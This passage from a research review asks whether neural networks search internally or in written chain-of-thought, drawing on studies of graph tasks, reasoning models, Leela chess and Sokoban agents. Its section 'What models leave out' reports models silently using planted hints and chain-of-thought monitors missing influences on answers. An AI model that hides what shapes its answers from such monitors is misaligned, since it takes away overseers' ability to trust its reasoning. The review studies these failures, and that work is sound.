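The trained networks did not double perfectly. In a six-layer model trained on graphs without shortcuts, between 69% and 86% of the merges joined the largest sets available. The model had more layers than the task required, so training put no pressure on it to do better. Another model, trained on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead, also did well at 13 and 14 steps, but its accuracy fell to 84% at 15 steps and about 50% at 17. It had learned to search far enough for its training problems, but had not learned a general method that would use all its layers.

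*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports a slower method in a six-layer network trained to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. The network had to write the path from the root to a given leaf, and did so correctly for 99.7% of unseen trees. Its first layer gathers each link into a single position, and the network copies the goal to the position where the next node will appear. Each later layer then moves one level up from the goal towards the root, so the network can cover five levels. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of each attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed almost as well as before.

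For longer paths, the network also uses positions whose own tokens are no longer needed, such as commas, as scratch space. It builds other pieces of the route there in parallel and joins them at the end. When the researchers disturbed these positions, performance was unchanged on paths of up to four steps, slightly worse on five-step paths and much worse on longer ones. If the pieces still don't connect, the network uses a heuristic that favours child nodes with children of their own.

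The order of the prompt limits this kind of preparation. The links come before the goal, and each position in a standard language model can read only what precedes it, so the scratch positions among the links have to build pieces of the route without information about the goal. GPT-4-turbo had a similar limit in the digit-list experiment, where it needed the instructions first. The set-merging networks did not have this limit, because the researchers let every position read every other.

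The tree network may not be searching at all. It climbs from the goal to the root, and because every node in a tree has only one parent, it never has to choose between candidates, even though the task looks like search. A high score on a planning task is therefore weak evidence of internal search unless researchers also know how the network gets its answers.

### Why training often misses a search that would fit

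Small networks can come close to their theoretical capacity when the problem has no branches. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) derives how many links of a chain a transformer can follow in one pass. The theory predicts that a three-layer model can always follow three links, can follow four only if the facts appear in a favourable order, and cannot follow five. A trained three-layer model scored 100% on three links, 46.1% on four and 25.1% on five.

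Branching graphs are harder to learn. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the researchers trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the maximum size rose towards 50 nodes, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. They then fixed the size at 31 nodes and varied the models from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. The larger models learned a partial solution faster, but they needed no less training to learn the full one. The models in principle had plenty of layers to run the doubling algorithm on these graphs, so the obstacle was learning it.

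Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, isolate this obstacle with star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The model sees the whole graph and a target at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to connect the target to the right one. In training, each model saw only one branch length and learned only whether its answer was right. Xu and colleagues then recorded the longest branch on which each model still did better than chance:

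| Model and setting | Steps |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned model, tested on longer branches than in training | 8 |
| Trained to write out the steps | 20 (the most attempted) |

These limits are generous, because beating chance with any one number of branches was enough to count. Pretrained models handled more branches than the small transformer, but not much longer ones. The fine-tuned models could carry out a longer procedure than they could discover in training. Those trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight steps only guessed, but those trained on shorter branches could handle some of those lengths at test time.

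Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of partial credit. A model that gets four of six steps right internally still has to guess the answer, so its partial progress gives gradient descent little signal. The set-merging networks trained on a mixture of easy and hard graphs, so they could learn a short search first and then extend it. That mixture is probably closer to how companies train reasoning models, whose problems vary in difficulty, so the five-step ceiling may be too low for those models. But few real tasks have hundreds of millions of examples designed so that shortcuts fail.

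The training objective also affects whether a model learns to plan. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), models trained to predict one token at a time stayed at chance accuracy (50%) on star graphs with two branches. During this training, a model sees the correct path so far, so it can copy each node after the first from the list of links, and only the first choice requires planning. Models that had to predict several future tokens at once could not rely on this copying, and they learned to plan.

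Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure in models that wrote only short chains of thought. Their graphs had several sections in a row, each with dead ends. The success rate of models trained to write a direct path matched the chance that a depth-first search would make no wrong turns, which halved with each extra section. These models could have avoided the dead ends by looking ahead, only three steps in one of the graphs, but they could not distinguish one unvisited neighbour from another. Models that wrote out the whole search, including wrong turns, avoided this decline.

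In the table, the models that wrote out their steps needed only 20 training updates. But they also received a correct example of every step, whereas the others learned only from the final answer, so the comparison doesn't settle which kind of search is easier to learn. Reinforcement learning on final answers provides no such examples, although a pretrained model has already read plenty of human reasoning.

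Search can still be hard to learn when the model writes out its steps. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* also trained small models to predict each move of a written depth-first search. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but the models still struggled more as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. However, Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough to carry out the search efficiently and that gradient descent can find the right weights if the training data are suitably curated.

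### Long searches and short ones

Unless a problem has a parallel shortcut like the one for graphs, a standard transformer cannot work through a plan with thousands of dependent decisions while computing one token, so it has to write out some of the plan. But the limit applies to each token separately, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens can run a short internal search 1,000 times.

Even a few steps of internal look-ahead could make a written search much shorter, because the model could discard bad options early. If seeing that an option is bad takes only about five steps, the results from star graphs suggest that a large model might be able to do it without writing anything, at least on simple problems. The text could then look like a short, sensible search even though the model had rejected most of the alternatives internally.

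The serial limit also narrows the substitution view. Training could never have produced an internal search too long for one forward pass, so written search cannot have displaced it. Writing makes such a search possible. If a chain of thought does displace internal search, it can only displace searches short enough to fit in one forward pass, which these limits do not rule out.

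## Do reasoning models really search in the text they write?

The displacement argument holds only if the model searches in its written steps. If a model computes its answer before writing the steps, or doesn't use them when it answers, they can't have replaced any search in its activations.

Puzzles based on the game Countdown show what written search looks like. The player combines some numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 6 and 8, the target is 38, and the player must use each number once. A reasoning model might write:

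| Text | What the step does |
|---|---|
| 5 × 8 = 40, and 40 − 2 = 38. | Proposes a candidate |
| But that leaves out the 6. | Checks it |
| Go back and try 6 × 8 = 48. | Backtracks and proposes another |
| To get from 48 to 38, I have to subtract 10. | Works backwards from the target |
| So I need to make 10 from 5 and 2. | Sets a subgoal |
| 5 × 2 = 10, and 48 − 10 = 38. | Reaches the subgoal and the target |
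| That uses all four numbers once. | Checks the answer |

This is search in the sense used here, because the text contains two candidates and the checks that decide between them. But the model wrote down only two of the 24 possible first moves (four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows four operations). The trace would look the same whether a heuristic such as "start with a product near the target" picked those two or the model compared several options in its activations.

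### Where written search comes from

A few months before OpenAI released o1, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) taught a small model to search by training it on written records of searches. For their paper, *Stream of Search (SoS)*, they ran 12 simple search programs on 500,000 Countdown problems and wrote out each run, including the dead ends. Only about 57% of the runs found a solution. Even so, the model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, while an identical model trained only on ideal solutions solved 25.73%. After further training that rewarded correct answers, it solved 36% of the training problems that the search programs had left unsolved.

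The written runs included each state, each choice of where to look next and each step back. They left out the estimates of how promising a state was and the reasons for discarding one. The researchers expected the model to develop its own internal versions of these and improve them with training. So even in a model designed to search in text, much of the scoring was not in the text.

Reinforcement learning produces written search in some models much more readily than in others. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same training on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked far more often than Llama.

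To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of worked examples that contained these behaviours. Reinforcement learning then brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples with wrong answers helped as much as those with right answers. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not help, so the benefit did not come from the extra tokens alone. Training on mathematical web pages with a lot of checking and backtracking also closed the gap.

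Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. This supports Roger's argument that written search is easy to learn because pretraining has already supplied most of it. They also noticed that late in training, Qwen stopped writing that a result was too high and simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Comparing a result with a target takes very little computation, but it is one part of the search that disappeared from the text.

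### What reinforcement learning adds

Other studies also find that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often models use skills they already have. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), training raised the combined share of checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from about 11% of reasoning steps to 17%, but backtracking alone rose only from 5.6% to 6.4%. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), models became more lenient, rejecting fewer correct steps but accepting more wrong ones, and it isn't clear that they got better at checking.

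Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Training raised the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.00% to 19.32% on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, up from 0.3 before training. The researchers then had the original model write the responses, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. These replacements made up about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement in accuracy.

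Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% by itself. Inserting words like "Wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later replacements, and neither did making the original model commit to its own most likely token at the same points. The benefit depended on which token the trained model chose there, and the model makes that choice in a forward pass. Reinforcement learning had therefore improved the written search largely by changing a small number of decisions inside the network, though the experiment doesn't show whether the network compares options when it makes them.

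Given 256 attempts per problem, the original model with these replacements solved 67.5% of the problems, and the fully trained model solved 61.4%. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which untrained models catch up with their trained versions if both get enough attempts. This is good reason to think training makes existing solutions easier to find more than it creates new ones.

Still, a model can learn to backtrack without being shown examples of it. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that a model trained only on shortest solutions never learns to backtrack, but that reinforcement learning can teach it to backtrack consistently. The reward depends only on the final answer and the length of the output. While exploring, the model sometimes takes a wrong branch and turns back, and training can then reinforce that behaviour.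 The proof and the experiments are compatible if "amplify" includes behaviour that a model produces only occasionally by chance.

### Why a few hard steps matter so much

In *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer a theory that could explain why so few choices make such a difference. They treat a chain of thought as a random walk between statements. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect the statements into *K* dense clusters of roughly *M* statements each. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another. Where a hard step is possible, the walk takes it with a small probability of about ε.

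The walk is at such a statement only about 1/*M* of the time, so leaving a cluster takes around *M*/ε steps. If a solution passes through a fixed share of the clusters, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\text{expected number of steps} \approx \frac{KM}{\varepsilon}.$$

With five clusters of 20 statements and ε = 0.0001, this comes to a million steps. Raising ε to 0.0005 reduces it to 200,000.

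To raise ε, Kim and colleagues start several walks from one statement, use them to map the cluster, and record the step by which each walk leaves. Rewarding the recorded steps makes them more probable and barely changes the rest of the model. Making every unlikely step more likely would be a poor alternative, because many unlikely steps stay inside the same cluster. They also prove that some problems are out of reach for a learner that can explore only the neighbourhood of a single chain, however cleverly it explores. Such a learner may be unable to tell a step into a new cluster from an unlikely step within the old one.

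In this theory, the search happens during training. Afterwards, the model takes the hard steps more often, without comparing them with alternatives. A smaller model trained only on moves between clusters needs about *K* steps to reach its target, no matter how rare the hard steps originally were. So a fluent chain of thought might follow heuristics learned from an earlier search, like the grandmaster with one second to move, which would reduce the need for both written and internal search. But the theory can't be used to test for internal search, because each step in it depends only on the current statement and involves no hidden computation.

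### Testing whether the answer depends on the text

The most direct way to find out whether written reasoning matters is to change it and see what happens to the answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, compare the probability *p* of the model's answer after its own reasoning with the probability *p′* after an intervention:

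$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p - \log p'}{-(\log p + \log p')}$$

If *p* is 0.9 and deleting the reasoning lowers it to 0.1, the score is 0.91. If deletion lowers *p* only to 0.8, the score is 0.36, and if *p* doesn't change, the score is zero. A second version of the test replaces the reasoning with an equally long text about an unrelated problem. If the answer stays the same, the content of the reasoning did not matter, although the model may still have used the extra forward passes.

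These tests treat the chain of thought as a whole. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps by slightly altering the numbers in each one and measuring the effect on the model's confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier numbers also altered, because changing a useful step may have little effect if it duplicates something already in the text. They then averaged the two effects.

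Zhao and colleagues found that about 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6, a large Chinese model, wrote on competition mathematics problems had almost no effect. For Qwen3.6-35B, the figure was nearly 60%. They call such steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one case, the model wrote a correct check but ignored it and gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers. In the model they used to test deletion, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

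*Thought Anchors* (2025) had models rewrite their reasoning from a given sentence onwards and measured how much the final answers changed. Sentences in which the model made a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than those in which it recalled a fact or did a calculation. Choosing an approach and deciding whether to abandon it are the parts of written reasoning that most resemble search, so this is some of the better evidence that searching in text helps determine the answer.

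### When the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after every sentence and made them answer immediately. The models' confidence in their eventual answer usually jumped at a single sentence. In one model, gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. This model settled on its answer after 43–68% of its reasoning, depending on the test, whereas a Gemma 4 model often did so after 13–23%. Both then kept writing, often with apparent doubts and further checks.

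The reasoning before the jump did look like search. In many cases the model became confident in one or more other answers, then dropped them. Chains with such intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as chains without them, and separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same guesses. The guesses came from forcing the model to answer at each cut-off point, so they show what it would have answered there, which may differ from the answers discussed in the text.

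The researchers then altered 20% of the numbers either before or after the jump. The model, gpt-oss-20b, kept its answer in 61% of runs when the errors came before the jump and in 95% when they came after. The comparison is uneven because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when only the later part had errors. Still, the result does show that the model had written down enough to support its answer by the time of the jump.

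Some steps after the jump to the final answer can still be useful. If a check finds an error and changes the answer, the jump comes later, and the check counts as part of the reasoning before it. The steps after the jump are therefore mostly checks that found nothing wrong. A model can't predict which checks will find nothing. In reinforcement learning, checking is worth the extra steps if it corrects enough wrong answers across many problems, even if it makes no difference on most of them.

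*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that written reflection mostly confirms the answer the model already has. But including reflection in the training data makes models' first attempts more accurate. Practice at written search may therefore improve the choices a model makes before it writes any correction. If written search simply replaced work inside the network, one would expect the opposite.

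### Easy and hard problems

How much the text matters depends on how hard the problem is for the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' activations during reasoning. A separate model tried to predict the same answers from the text alone. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probes were accurate almost from the start, long before the text revealed an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved alongside the text-based predictions.

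The researchers measured the gap by comparing how fast the two kinds of prediction improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, the easier test, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the tests was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping as soon as a probe reached high confidence saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also registered a large change, so they were not just a habit of style. It's less clear that these passages and the probe changes occurred at the same moment.

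How hard a question is depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probes could read the answer earlier in larger models, probably because those models had memorised more. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found another case in which the choice came before the text. Before a model wrote any reasoning, a probe could sometimes predict whether it would use an external tool. Altering the activations reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the model's reasoning often justified the new decision.

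Scalena and colleagues disagree with Boppana and colleagues about how much a problem's difficulty matters, and find that the model family matters more. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of problems, because Scalena and colleagues excluded any problem the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. That would remove many of the easy questions on which the text matters least.

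These results narrow the range of problems on which written search could displace internal search. On the easiest problems, the model gets its answer from its activations without searching, so there is no internal search to displace. On the hardest, written search fails too often to displace much. Displacement is most likely on the problems in between, which a model can't answer directly but reliably solves in writing. That range moves as models improve, and a larger model may recall some answers that today's models search for in writing.

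### What models leave out

Other studies plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints as little as 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Using those hints took almost no computation. But Emmons and colleagues found that when using the hint required a calculation, Google's Gemini models rarely followed it, and when they did, they wrote the calculation out.

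Arav Dhoot repeated the test on 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026). Every model gave the wrong answer suggested by a simple hint, without mentioning the hint, more often than it gave that answer with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, the increase never exceeded 5 points. Models differed in which calculations they had to write out. Without writing anything, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could use hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but most of the others could not.

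Models also write their reasoning down for reasons other than the need to compute. Even when a model could work out a hint silently, it mentioned the hint more than 70% of the time. Dhoot suspects that post-training encourages this openness. If so, written steps are sometimes a habit, and they don't prove that the model couldn't do the same work internally.

There is also some doubt about why hard hints produce so little hidden influence. According to *Necessity protects chain of thought monitoring by prevention*, misleading cues almost never changed the answer when a task required written reasoning, but changed it up to 41% of the time when reasoning was optional. In the worst case, the model acknowledged the cue in one of 489 chains of thought. On this reading, required reasoning prevents cues from changing the answer, but doesn't make the model more likely to disclose a cue that does change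 it.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers might make the text more informative, since better reasoning earns more reward. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracked two small reasoning models during such training. At intervals, another model read the reasoning and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score was this judge's accuracy when the hint had influenced the answer multiplied by its accuracy when the hint had not, so 80% and 75% would give 0.60.

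The score rose mostly early in training. With a mixture of tasks, it rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by 0.09 in the next 500. With mathematics alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. Capability kept improving in most settings even as the score's gains slowed or reversed. One model reached an average score of 0.39 when trained on easy problems but 0.21 when trained on hard ones, probably because it solved too few of the hard problems to learn much from them.

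Models also scored lower on harder test problems. This can be consistent with *Reasoning Theater*, despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies measure different things. A model can work through a hard problem in text and still use a hint without saying so, especially if it can't finish the problem otherwise. Xiong and colleagues trace the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt. They found no sign that the answers depended more on the reasoning, and attention from the answer to the reasoning was lower in the models with higher scores. More informative text is therefore poor evidence that search has moved into the text.

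A necessary chain of thought can leave out part of the scoring as well. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult medical cases and counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the diagnosis without it. They then removed one detail about the patient and compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis. If it does so 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

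By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, yet the models almost never mentioned either as a reason. The models needed the written work, but they could add the effect of a single detail within a forward pass. In a search, they could do the same with any consideration simple enough to apply in one step, so the text might list every candidate diagnosis and still omit something that decided between them.

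## Do networks still learn to look ahead internally when search is available outside them?

Chess provides the closest existing test. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, combines its network with a Monte Carlo tree search. The network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which lines of play to explore. The search is hand-written code that runs outside the network. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that built-in search of this kind might make a network less likely to learn its own. If so, we would expect Leela's network to judge positions without looking ahead and leave that to the tree search.

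### Look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network with the tree search switched off. Even with one forward pass per move, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square.

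The researchers collected puzzles with a single winning line, then dropped those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting both sides' turns. The knight sacrifice makes sense only if the player has foreseen the rook move.

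The first experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. The researchers ran Leela on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, for example with one piece removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so that simple heuristics would mostly miss the difference. Then they copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run.

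At layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55. Leela's choice therefore depended heavily on information stored at a square that its piece would not reach until its next turn.

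The second experiment tested attention heads, the components that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting that connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the researchers blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information from the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Leela seems to use these heads to work out what the piece would do once it arrived.

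Finally, a probe predicted the third move's destination from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network. The other two experiments are stronger evidence because changing the network's internal information also changed its choice of move.

Search involves comparing lines, whereas a player can see that a sacrifice leads to mate without considering any other move. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this with 609 puzzles that had two good first moves, between which the network was almost evenly split. Patching the square where the third move of one line would land often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The network was representing two candidates, and making one look worse shifted its choice,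 which is close to the test for internal search proposed at the start. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though probes could decode that move only weakly.

Cruz warns that this could still be sophisticated pattern matching. The network might recognise both combinations as familiar patterns without working through the moves of either.

Look-ahead also does not always decide Leela's move, because heuristics can override it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which Leela would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but did not choose it in the final output. The look-ahead mechanism was working on these puzzles too. However, 87.3% of them involved a sacrifice, and the late layers favour safe play. Adjusting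 the activations to weaken that preference recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

### What Leela's training rewards

Leela's network learned to look ahead despite having a tree search outside it, so external search does not by itself remove the reason to learn internal search. But Leela's training directly rewards the network for reproducing the results of the external search. For each position, the tree search visits some moves more often than others, and training adjusts the network to predict those visits:

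$$\text{loss} = -\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)} \log \pi(a)$$

Here *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to move *a*, and *π*(*a*) is the probability that the network gives that move. Suppose 90% of the search's visits go to a knight sacrifice and 10% to a quiet move. A network that gives each move a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, while one that matches the search's proportions has a loss of 0.33. The search used many forward passes to produce those proportions, and the network has to predict them in one. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches run by an earlier model, but this creates the same pressure.

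A reasoning model usually receives its reward after the written search has finished, so a model that starts badly and recovers can still receive the full reward. Sandmann and colleagues nevertheless see a resemblance to Leela. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of successful chains of thought more likely, so the outcome of one search changes the network that guides the next.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the Countdown puzzle from the previous section. Eight begin with 5 × 8, of which four succeed, and eight begin with 6 × 8, of which six succeed. Under DeepSeek's formula, the attempts that begin with 6 × 8 have an average advantage of +0.26, and the others −0.26. The model therefore becomes more likely to begin with 6 × 8, much as Leela's network learns to favour the moves that its search visited most.

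Suppose the model gets better at noticing a bad start and recovers every time. All 16 attempts then succeed, so every advantage is zero and the reward favours neither start. Leela's network would still incur a loss for a bad first guess, even if the tree search always corrected it. The substitution view depends on this difference. Written search can remove the reward for choosing well internally, but only on problems where the model nearly always recovers.

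On harder problems, a reasoning model may have a stronger incentive than Leela to learn to look ahead internally. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a tree search can overcome a bias in its network by passing results from later positions back up the tree. On the puzzles where Leela's network dropped the winning move, the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on that move. A reasoning model has no such correction during training. Its own tendencies determine how often it finds a successful chain, and if no attempt succeeds, it learns nothing from the problem.

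Other training steps come closer to Leela's. The table compares them by what the model has to produce:

| Training step | What the model has to produce | Does this reward compressing the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's move prediction | The search's verdict, before any search | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on answers that long reasoning found | The answer, with no reasoning | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on shortened reasoning | The remaining steps, without the ones removed | Yes, for the missing steps |
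| Fine-tuning on full reasoning, dead ends included | The search itself | Very little |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Any text that ends in a right answer | Only if early choices affect success |

Pretraining is probably a major source of internal lookahead. People usually publish a proof or a poem without the discarded drafts, so a model that learns to predict the finished text has to anticipate the results of thinking it never sees. A base model may therefore have learned some internal planning before it wrote its first chain of thought.

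But rewarding a model for compressing search does not guarantee that it will learn to do so. In *Stream of Search*, the model trained only on ideal Countdown solutions solved about half as many problems as the one trained on whole searches. Leela had the advantages of a separate token for every square and visit counts that gave the network partial credit for getting closer to the right answer.

Leela also provides some evidence that internal and external search are complements. With enough tree search, the full engine finds the winning moves that its network discards, but it needs more search than it would if the second-last layer guided it instead of the final one. On puzzles that the network already solves, the engine needs less search with the final layer. Better internal guidance reduces the external search needed, as pruning did in the earlier example.

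### Sokoban agents with no external search

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a Sokoban agent that has no tree search and no built-in model of the rules. The agent learned to play from reward alone, using a recurrent network whose three layers run three times before each move.

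Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a probe to read the direction in which the agent would later push a box off each square. Together, these directions formed routes between boxes and targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one level, the agent first formed a short route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. The agent's plans became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start.

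To find out whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered its activations so that the squares on the short route registered as places it would never use, and the start of the long route registered as the way to go. The percentages show how often the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Layer altered | Agent's own path | Path of a box |
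|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (random change: 33.7%) | 56.2% (random change: 31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (random change: 29.8%) | 72.7% (random change: 30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (random change: 27.8%) | 80.6% (random change: 4.1%) |

Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand, and most had only one real decision. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tested a similar agent on hard standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. Altering the activations redirected a box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if the box could be redirected in any of the three alternative directions, which allows for the agent's refusal to make some obviously bad pushes.

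They defined search much as this report does and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not do it. The agent had a plan and revised it, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once or gave each one a value. Their follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), revised this account. It traced the plan to particular sets of activations, called path channels. Each channel stands for a direction, and a high value at a square means a box there will move that way.

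The agent builds a route by spreading high values from square to square, starting at both ends. An obstacle produces negative values, which spread back along the route and erase it, and another route can then emerge. If two routes are equally good, both are active at first. The channels for different directions suppress one another, so the route that is slightly stronger at the box's square soon suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active.

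This is search, since the network holds two candidate routes and chooses between them by the strength of their activations. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a mesa-optimiser, because the values behave somewhat like an internal estimate of reward that differs from the real reward. Training subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward for each step, but the values do not encode a route's length. The agent prefers short routes because they connect to the target first. It is debatable whether values like these amount to an explicitly represented objective, but the search itself is about as well documented as any in a trained network.

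The agent also learned to get more computation. At the start of some levels, it walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When they gave it six steps of computation without penalty before the level began, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these versions replaced many of the circling steps with waiting.

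Walking in circles, like writing a chain of thought, gives the network another run at each step to improve its plan. But the circles contain no candidate plans or checks that anyone could read. Here, the extra time led to more planning in the activations, as Hubinger and colleagues expected of networks with memory. A reasoning model's tokens could also allow more internal planning if the model used the extra forward passes for work it did not write down.

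### Planning for rhymes

Researchers can use rhyme to look for planning in language models, much as they look for future moves on a board in game-playing networks, because a poet has to know how a line will end before writing the middle. In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a line about a carrot that ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word, without much forethought.

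Instead, they found that internal features representing "rabbit" were already active at the line break. These features also influenced earlier words in the line, making the model more likely to write "like". When the researchers suppressed the features, the model wrote a line that could end in "habit". They then inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems. The model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time, changing the rest of the line to fit.

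The line that ended in "habit" suggests that the model had a second candidate, but it doesn't show that the model had compared the two words. The model might have planned to use "habit" only after the researchers suppressed "rabbit".

Later studies found this kind of planning in open models, but their results differ somewhat on how far it extends. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of it in even the smallest models tested, though the signs there were weaker, and shows that adding a simple difference of average activations could change the planned rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, probes at the line break detected information about the coming rhyme more clearly in larger models. Hanna and Ameisen, who are more cautious, found that Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters often identify a rhyme in advance, but that even the large ones seldom plan far ahead.

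These models plan for rhymes without any written reasoning, so the results show that language models have some foresight, but not what happens to it once they can reason in text.

### How far ahead a chain of thought looks

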